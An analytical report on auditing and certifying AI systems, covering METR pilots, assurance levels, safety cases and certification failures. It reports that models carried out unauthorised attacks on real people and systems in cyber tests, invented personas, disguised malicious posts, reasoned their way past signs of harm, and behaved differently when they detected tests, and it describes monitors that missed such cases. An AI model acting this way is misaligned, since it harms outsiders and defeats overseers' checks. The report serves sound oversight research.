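AIUC-1's quarterly retests reduce the risk that results go out of date. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A major release or a serious incident would lead to a new review, and software would continuously monitor faster changes.

Frequent retesting works best for changes that appear while a model is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for detecting shifts in a model's tendencies, but calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". If an update changes how a model behaves only when it does not detect a test, the new test results will look like the old ones.

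### Looking inside the model

Researchers can partly overcome this problem by studying a model's internal activity or its training data. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind exercise in which teams investigated a model after other researchers had planted a hidden objective in it. The teams with tools for examining the model's internals did considerably better than a team without access to the data.

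This result is encouraging, because ordinary tests are worst at finding hidden objectives. But the comparison doesn't show whether the tools or the data made the difference, and one unsuccessful team is a very small sample. An objective that researchers plant may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident over a long training run.

Probes have also done well at detecting deception. Those that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers scored between 0.96 and 0.999 at separating deceptive from honest answers in realistic scenarios, on the scale EvalDetectBench uses. Because probes can raise false alarms, an auditor could use one to choose which answers to investigate, but not to prove deception.

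Another approach is to make a model behave as if nobody were testing it. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2026) describes a model trained to add a harmless kind of label to its code more often during tests than in real use. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to suppress its recognition of the test, it wrote code as it would have in real use. They derived the adjustment from the original model, before training it to add the labels. This is useful because an auditor won't know in advance how a model behaves differently when it does not detect a test. It remains to be seen whether the method works as well on a harmful habit that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

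Developers already use some of these methods. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. A tester who could only talk to the finished model could not have seen this.

These methods require much more access than a certifier normally gets. Probes need the model's weights, its internal activity, and separate examples for checking that the probe works. The grader experiment needed unreleased versions of o3 and permission to retrain them. The researchers had both because OpenAI took part. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can ask for records of such experiments, but the standard audit procedure does not give the auditor the weights or the means to repeat the work. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that independent verifiers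 working under current laws also lack the necessary access.

Models with public weights are an exception. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, so a certifier with the right staff could run probes on it without asking permission. The certifier might still lack the training data, and a customer's adapted version may not be public.

### Which tests support which claims

The distinction that Seth and Sankarapu draw between claims that behavioural tests can and cannot support also applies to the claims that a buyer of the dosing assistant might care about:

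| Safety claim | Evidence that can support it | Access the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can make the assistant reveal patient records | One successful attack | The same access as a user |
| On adult wards, fewer than one in 100,000 suggestions is a dangerous overdose | About 300,000 independent, representative trials without a dangerous overdose | The version in use, and a reliable way to check the answers |
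| The assistant gives the right dose every time, however the doctor words the request | Repeated trials with several versions of each prescription | The same access as a user |
| Skilled attackers rarely succeed | A red team that can change tactics, with a stated amount of time | The full product, and preferably details of its defences |
| The assistant behaves as well in use as in tests | Checks of real use, and experiments that change what the model believes about its grader | Usage records, and permission to retrain copies |
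| The assistant has no hidden objective and does not deceive its users | Several kinds of internal evidence that agree, though current methods may support only a narrower claim | Weights, internal activity and preferably training data |
| The assistant is still safe after an update | New tests of the updated version, and monitoring in use | Continuing access to each new version |

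## Cases in which certified organisations or products failed

Several steps separate an auditor's records from the conclusion that a product is safe, and most of those steps have failed in real cases. These cases show how certification can fail, but not how often it does. Certificates for AI management are too new to have much of a record, so the first three cases concern security reports, breast implants and computer chips.

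### Delve and the leaked audit reports

Delve is a startup whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claims to work for one of Delve's clients, accused the startup of making up its clients' evidence and writing their auditors' conclusions (*Delve*, 2026).

According to DeepDelver, the software came with finished minutes for board meetings that never took place, and with ten standard risks that a client could adopt as its own risk assessment just by clicking "accept". A client could also publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any work. DeepDelver's employer had such a page, which mentioned a penetration test although the company had only run an automated vulnerability scan. Over the previous six months, more than 99% of Delve's clients had supposedly used the same two audit firms.

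Much of the evidence comes from a spreadsheet that Delve allegedly left open to the public, with links to hundreds of draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post from another compliance company, says that 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports shared the same template, and that the auditors' conclusions and test results were filled in before clients had described their systems. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* adds that the reports contained the same typo.

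Inc. reported that Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. This is a reasonable explanation for some of the matching text, because audit firms reuse wording. A month earlier, the Journal of Accountancy had warned about templated SOC 2 reports, quoting a director at Schellman who complained of reports that were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with the firms that produce cheap reports, but the complaint suggests that the practice extends beyond Delve.

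The more serious allegation is that test results existed before the evidence did, which templates can't explain. If it is true, the reports gave customers no information. Delve told DeepDelver's employer that it had never failed an audit, and by Bayes' rule, a pass is no evidence of a company's security if no company ever fails.

DeepDelver is not a neutral witness, and admits that the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. Some of the blame would therefore belong to the clients. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that they may also be legally liable.

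Several Delve clients, including the AI companies Lovable and 11x, have announced moves to rival platforms. WeMoral reports that the startup investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, that a class action followed, and that Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker. As of December 2026, no regulator, court or professional body appears to have published a finding on whether the allegations are true. If they are true, certification failed at its first step because the records were false, even if no intruder ever got into a client's systems.

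### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. To sell them in the European Union, it needed approval from a notified body, a private company that a government authorises to check medical devices. PIP chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system and visited regularly to check that PIP was still following it.

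In 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other makes. A French court later convicted PIP's founder of fraud.

TÜV Rheinland had examined a real quality system with written procedures and records, and PIP bought some of the approved gel. But the documents described a different product from the one that many women received. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before them, so this case also involves false evidence. An auditor could have read the quality manual carefully and missed the fraud, but a laboratory test of the gel in a few finished implants would probably have exposed it.

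Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that a look at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that it wasn't using the approved gel. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body, and it answered in February 2017, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*:

- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or go through the manufacturer's business records.
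- If there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.
- Notified bodies exist to protect patients, but national law decides whether a negligent one has to compensate them.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but an appeal court in Paris found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

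The judgment interprets a directive on medical devices, so it doesn't bind the certifiers of AI management systems. The first point is still a fair description of how those certifiers work. The second matters for the AI cases because it raises the question of what a certifier has to do once it learns that a certified company's product has done something dangerous.

European lawmakers changed the first point. The Medical Device Regulation, which they adopted two months after the judgment, requires notified bodies to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years and to test a sample of the devices, or of the manufacturing process, during that audit.

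An AI supplier could make the same substitution more easily than PIP did. Suppose the dosing firm tests a large model, records excellent results and gets its certificate, then switches to a smaller, cheaper model whenever demand is high. The test records are accurate, but many patients get their doses from an untested model. An auditor could catch this by sending a few hundred prescriptions to the live product at random times and comparing the error rate with the one in the records.

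### A flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

Infineon makes security chips for products such as passports, bank cards and the keys that people plug into a computer to log in. Many of these chips hold Common Criteria certificates at high assurance levels, which require evaluators to examine the actual product and try to attack it. This avoids the main weakness in the PIP case.

In September 2024 Thomas Roche, of the French security firm NinjaLab, published *EUCLEAK*, an attack on the software library that these chips use to sign messages. Roche demonstrated it on a YubiKey 5, a popular login key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

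The attack exploits the way the chip produces a digital signature. The chip holds a private key *d*, which must never leave it. For each message it picks a fresh secret number *k* and calculates a signature made up of two numbers, *r* and *s*. If *h* is a fingerprint of the message and *n* is a large public number, then

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Anyone can see *r*, *s* and *h*. An attacker who also learns *k* can calculate the private key, d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n, and make a working copy of the login key.

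The chip has to calculate k⁻¹, the inverse of *k*, and the time Infineon's library took to do this varied slightly with the value of *k*. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions during this step and used the timings to work out *k*.

The practical danger is limited. An attacker needs to get hold of the login key, open it, and measure it with equipment costing thousands of euros. Most owners are much safer with a vulnerable key than with only a password. The case is still striking as evidence about certification, because evaluators of security chips look for side-channel attacks of this type.

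The 80 evaluations that missed the flaw probably included far fewer than 80 fresh examinations of the step that leaked. Common Criteria lets evaluators of a product reuse results from an earlier evaluation of the chip inside it, which saves a lot of repeated work. Laboratories also tend to look for the same known attacks. The evaluations were therefore not independent. If they had been, and each had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been less than 2%.

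When the flaw became public, Infineon had already written a corrected library, but to Roche's knowledge it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation, so a buyer who insisted on a certified version would have got the flawed one.

### The July 2026 test incident

The AI cases are harder to classify because nobody has suggested that the companies' certificates rest on false evidence. The best documented case occurred during a government test in July 2026. AISI was comparing two of its cyber ranges by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. Each model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do.

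UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that models took 19 actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended test in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that the victim will later install. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also tried to persuade real people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious files. One agent posted public instructions for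 reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed those instructions.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. It discovered the activity only because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour.

UK AISI's own procedures were partly to blame. A faulty prompt led the agents in some runs to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. One of the main purposes of a management system is to prompt such reviews, so better process might well have prevented this incident, though it could not have changed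 how the model was inclined to behave.

### Replaying the incident

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so it might have made an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation.

On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took this summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program made up the replies from the internet, so nothing the model did could reach anyone.

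With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in each of 25 runs. The researchers also questioned the model directly at the same point, and after about four additions it usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model stopped in most runs but still attacked in 3 of 25.

This gap matters for any audit that relies on asking a model questions. A tester who asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable would have got the right answer but learned very little about what the model did in the middle of a difficult task. Five other models also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said a real person would suffer. Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack.

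Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was fictional. Most often it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, but many human programmers keep such a file. Sometimes it treated the year, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. All the invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues recorded favoured continuing the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They had no access to the training data, so their evidence for that cause is indirect.

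They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
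| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The later Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, but the improvement is hard to interpret because they considered much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so it might behave differently with a real internet connection. The zero for GPT-5.5 is also less reassuring than it looks, because the main reasons it gave for not attacking were practical obstacles.

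### Agents that reached other companies' systems

Anthropic had already found similar behaviour in its own tests. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and it later found a fourth. All four occurred in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from AISI's test, where internet access was deliberate.

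| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in PyPI, the main public library for the Python language. After 15 outside systems installed it, the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database. | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real, but assumed that it was a permitted target |
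| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Misread them at first, then stopped when it realised |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had sincerely believed that everything was simulated. It later withdrew that explanation and concluded, in a fuller assessment, that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

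Anthropic's existing checks did not help much. Its pre-release tests did not reveal misbehaviour this serious. It also tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. An auditor who sampled the records of such a monitor would have found a correctly filed report of no problem. But the filters on Anthropic's public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents, and so would its new live monitors.

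Järviniemi and colleagues cite further incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. In one of the OpenAI incidents, agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Whether the certificates failed

Anthropic and OpenAI both held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates while this was happening. This could mean either that the certificates failed or that they never covered this kind of problem.

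The scopes of both certificates include model development, so they almost certainly covered Anthropic's tests before release and probably covered the tests that OpenAI ran itself. Bodkin and colleagues observe that rules applying only at release would miss some of the recent incidents, because the models involved were not yet public, but the two certificates at least avoid that gap.

AISI's test is different because AISI ran it on its own systems. No developer's management system covered AISI's decisions about internet access and monitoring. The developers' certificates could cover only the developers' own decisions, such as handing over models without filters.

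Even an incident within the scope may not break any requirement. The argument that certification failed is strongest for Anthropic's misconfigured exercises. The earliest incident dates from January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. For months, a supplier's test environment was connected to the internet while the people using it believed it was offline. The standard's 38 controls include supplier relations and event logs. An auditor needs no special knowledge of language models to ask how the company knows that a test environment is offline and to watch somebody check. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's auditor asked, and the auditor's sample may not have included this supplier.

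The second reading fits the models' behaviour much better, because the standard lets the company choose its tests. Anthropic had a large testing programme, but it had never included a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. To catch the behaviour, the auditor would have had to think of a test that Anthropic's own specialists had not thought of.

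Anthropic also responded much as the standard's clause on correcting problems requires. It notified the people affected, searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases, added tests, and set conditions for partners to meet before running unreleased models without safeguards. A company can therefore have a serious incident and still pass its next audit, possibly with better records than usual.

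Anthropic's own tests also missed the problem, so behavioural testing did not initially do better than the process audit. But once the researchers knew what to look for, they could measure it, compare eight models and find that later versions attacked less often, which no further paperwork would have shown.

Neither UK AISI's report nor Anthropic's summary of its response mentions a certifier. Both organisations turned to METR. Its investigation at Anthropic is much deeper than a surveillance audit. The agreement runs for at least eight weeks and lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information.

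Schellman, which issued both companies' certificates, could have responded to the incidents. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier may visit a client at short notice to investigate a complaint, and must suspend a certificate if the management system has seriously or persistently failed to meet the requirements. But the certifier doesn't have to publish what it finds, so outsiders can't conclude from its silence that it did nothing. The Court of Justice expected more of notified bodies, which must act if they have evidence that a device is faulty. A large customer could reasonably ask Anthropic whether its auditor reviewed the incidents and what it concluded.

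### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In one recent case, evidence about a model's behaviour did stop a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

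A bad test result does not always have this effect. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on the day of the Reuters report, described tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Before that model's release, AISI had found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released it anyway. There may have been good reasons for treating the two models differently. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have done worse on tests that matter for ordinary customers. Still, a test result can only stop a release if the company has decided what counts as failing and someone has the authority to block it.

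A management system is supposed to provide both. If OpenAI had written its alignment standard before it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, the people who wanted to release the model would have found it harder to argue that the results were good enough. So a management system quite plausibly helped.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI's certified management system led it to hold back models on the basis of tests. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which tied releases to tests for dangerous capabilities, in December 2023, the same month that ISO/IEC 42001 first appeared, so the practice can't have come from the certificate. Similarly, Anthropic said that its certification built on existing work, including its policy for scaling up models safely. The summer's incidents also gave OpenAI an obvious reason to be stricter about models that exceed their instructions, whatever its certificate required.

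OpenAI could also have kept the same certificate with a lower alignment standard that GPT-6.1 Astra might have met. To tell whether the management system made a difference, someone would need records showing when OpenAI set the standard, who could overrule it, and whether anybody tried. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor is entitled to ask for those records, but customers and the public are not.

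## Pilots and proposals that join process audits to model testing

Certifiers normally work from records, while red teams work from tests. Since 2025, a few assessors have had some records and some tests to work from, and several groups have proposed ways to make this routine, though most of the proposals are untried.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits of leading developers on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level indicates how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, so an audit could have a high level and still conclude that a company's safeguards are very poor.

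| Level | Time | What the auditor can use | Trust in the company's word | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Takes most statements at face value | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's internals, training and test logs, decision records, and interviews across the company | Relies mainly on its own evidence, but assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it | The auditor repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
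| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any process or decision | Checks every important claim, but assumes that its monitoring tools work | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware and short-notice inspections | Assumes that the company may be cheating | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

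In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for advanced AI in general, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels were not yet feasible, but they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

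AAL-2 would fix two weaknesses of ordinary certification. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, which would probably expose invented or selectively reported results. The auditor also builds a statistical signature of the tested model and checks whether the model in use matches it, which could reveal whether the dosing firm switched to a cheaper model at busy times. AAL-2 does not solve the sampling problem, because a system that nobody examined could be much worse than the ones the auditor saw.

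The higher levels mostly add protection against a dishonest company rather than a dishonest model. Even at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues accept that the auditor could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques. Full access doesn't help an auditor find a hidden objective if nobody knows how to find one.

One obstacle is that companies don't want to hand over their models, and auditors don't want to reveal their tests. Brundage and colleagues report a trial of software from the non-profit OpenMined, in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected hardware to run evaluations without revealing either side's secrets to the other. So far the method has worked only on small systems not in commercial use.

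### METR's first review of Anthropic

The best documented pilot began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave the evaluator METR a draft report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose.

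METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the reviewers saw the unredacted draft, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and sample data from tests of the models' alignment. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions. A model penalised for this might learn to keep such intentions out of its written reasoning.

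Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. METR asked for details, and when Anthropic looked again, it found that the pressure may not have been negligible, which led to changes in the report. Nobody seems to have lied, but an auditor who had filed the first answer would have had a record that was wrong on an important point.

METR's main dispute with Anthropic followed from this. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that some bad behaviour might need hardly any reasoning. A model could learn to recognise a test, or avoid mentioning a misaligned goal, without reasoning in words. METR therefore thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out evaluation awareness. It also complained that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research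 or poison training data.

METR's review changed the report. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, partly because the models were not very capable.

METR did not check all of Anthropic's statements. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, but managed to interview only one. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model, which mattered for judging how capable it might be. The documents METR saw resemble those for AAL-2, but its reliance on Anthropic's word was closer to AAL-1.

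### The pilots of 2026

METR has since run several more pilots, mostly with Anthropic. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. The terms varied a great deal:

| Pilot | What METR had to work with | What the companies could do to the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March | The unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Redact it or veto it |
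| Assessment of four companies' internal AI agents, February to March | The companies' most capable internal models and non-public information about their use | Redact their own information or leave silently, but not veto the report |
| Pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5, September | Ten business days of access for five test tasks, among other evidence | Review and edit it |
| Review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August risk report, October | Only Anthropic's internal report | Redact it or veto it |
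| Assessment of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and interviews with about 15 employees | Redact non-public information, which METR could disclose |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticizes a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic had reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them, and thought that such a small survey would not reliably catch a dangerous new capability anyway.

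METR examined whether the survey supported the conclusion, while an ordinary auditor might have accepted the survey as evidence that Anthropic had assessed the risk. After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommended reading the earlier one, so readers can see what Anthropic's draft looked like before outside criticism.

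After the revisions, METR was still uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said its confidence rested partly on the model's having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because an early version of Opus 4.6 had apparently already carried out the break-in without anyone noticing.

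In May, METR (2026) went further and found the evidence in another part of Anthropic's reporting inadequate. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, and had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. A pass-or-fail certificate can't record that a claim is probably true but that the company hasn't shown it.

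The widest pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one that was hard to shut down.

METR acknowledges making concessions to get the companies to take part. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, so a future report of this kind might cover only companies that expect to look good. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and a buyer can reasonably trust what the report contains, but if the report doesn't mention a problem, that is only weak evidence that METR found none.

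The other two pilots from the autumn were much narrower. METR (2026) did not try to assess Opus 5.5's alignment or Anthropic's compliance with its own policies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on what Anthropic had written. Both are outside assessments by METR, but anyone citing them should say which kind.

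### Safety cases

Anthropic's sabotage reports are close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify such arguments from AAL-2 upwards, and eventually want one for the whole organisation. Writing a safety case means starting with the claim and explaining why the evidence supports it, whereas a certifier starts with a list of controls and looks for evidence of each.

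Suppose the dosing assistant becomes an agent that sends orders directly to the pharmacy, with a separate filter that blocks dangerous ones. A very small safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On adult wards, no more than one in 100,000 of the agent's orders reaches the pharmacy as a dangerous overdose |
| Argument | The agent writes a dangerous order at most once in 1,000 times, and the filter misses at most one in 100 of those |
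| Evidence about the agent | 3,000 independent, realistic trials without a dangerous order |
| Evidence about the filter | 300 dangerous orders planted by testers, all of them blocked |
| Assumptions | The filter catches the agent's own mistakes as well as it catches planted ones; no order can bypass it; the hospital runs the tested versions |

By the 3/*n* rule, the trials put an upper limit of 3/3,000 on the agent's error rate and 3/300 on the filter's miss rate:

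1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Each limit has 95% confidence, so the firm can be at least 90% confident that both hold. Testing the whole system directly would take about 300,000 trials, compared with 3,300 here, but the smaller number is enough only if the assumptions hold. If the agent and the filter both look up maximum doses in the same faulty table, the filter will miss the mistakes the agent makes, and the limit goes back to one in 1,000. The independently written aircraft programs that failed on the same inputs had this problem.

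A safety case therefore restores the connection between the evidence and the particular harm, because its author has to explain in writing how the evidence bears on that harm. It doesn't establish that the assumptions are true. An auditor could check the assumption about the shared table in an afternoon, but only if someone had noticed it and written it down.

### The Nimrod Review

Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, the Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because escaped fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that should have identified this danger.

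Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published the Nimrod Review in 2009. His main criticism was that almost everyone involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown for some 30 years. Writing the safety case became a matter of producing documents to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but the Ministry of Defence still accepted the work.

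The same thing could happen with AI. METR made a mild form of the "safe anyway" argument when it relied on weeks of public use without a major incident, although it said openly how much weight it gave this evidence.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to read, having the people who operate the equipment write them, and renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the more basic objection that people arguing that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them, so somebody should try to show that it is unsafe. An outside reviewer can do this. METR did so fairly well for Anthropic, but it had no power to reject the report.

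### What aviation does differently

Makers of airliner software agree with the regulator in advance on what evidence they will produce. Under the DO-178C standard, they first classify how bad a failure would be. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for software whose failure would have a minor effect. The maker submits a plan early in the project, so the regulator can object before most of the code exists.

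Agreeing on tests and pass marks with a regulator in advance fixes a weakness of ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a company choose its own. If the dosing firm had to agree on an acceptable error rate and test cases before training the assistant, it couldn't lower its pass mark to 95% after a disappointing result.

Deciding early what evidence to require works badly if the product then changes. Late in the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing gave a flight-control program much more power over the aircraft, and key people at the regulator did not fully understand the change. The program contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, and they often discover what a model can do only after training it.

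Part of the aviation evidence also has no equivalent for a language model. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome. Engineers can show this because they can read the program, but nobody can read a model's weights in this way. A regulator could still decide in advance on the tests, the pass mark and the consequences of failing.

### Who would do the auditing

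People disagree about who should carry out audits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, holds that outside assessment should complement internal work. This position serves its members' interests, but it is also largely right. Developers know their systems better than any outsider, and most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic's own staff. In the reviews, outsiders contributed mainly by noticing when the evidence didn't support the conclusion.

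Bodkin and colleagues report that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark want governments to license private verifiers and require developers to use them. Hadfield is one of Bodkin's co-authors, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the developers that verifiers would check. A verifier that passed every developer could lose its licence. But the certifier in the PIP breast implant case was also a private company authorised by a government, and it missed the fraud. If developers can choose among licensed verifiers, the verifiers would still have a reason to be lenient, because strict ones could lose clients.

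Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of American public companies. It would have government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could get auditors to report what they actually found, as the unannounced repeat readings did in Gujarat. To do this, it would have to repeat some of the auditors' tests, because reviewing their files would only add another layer of records.

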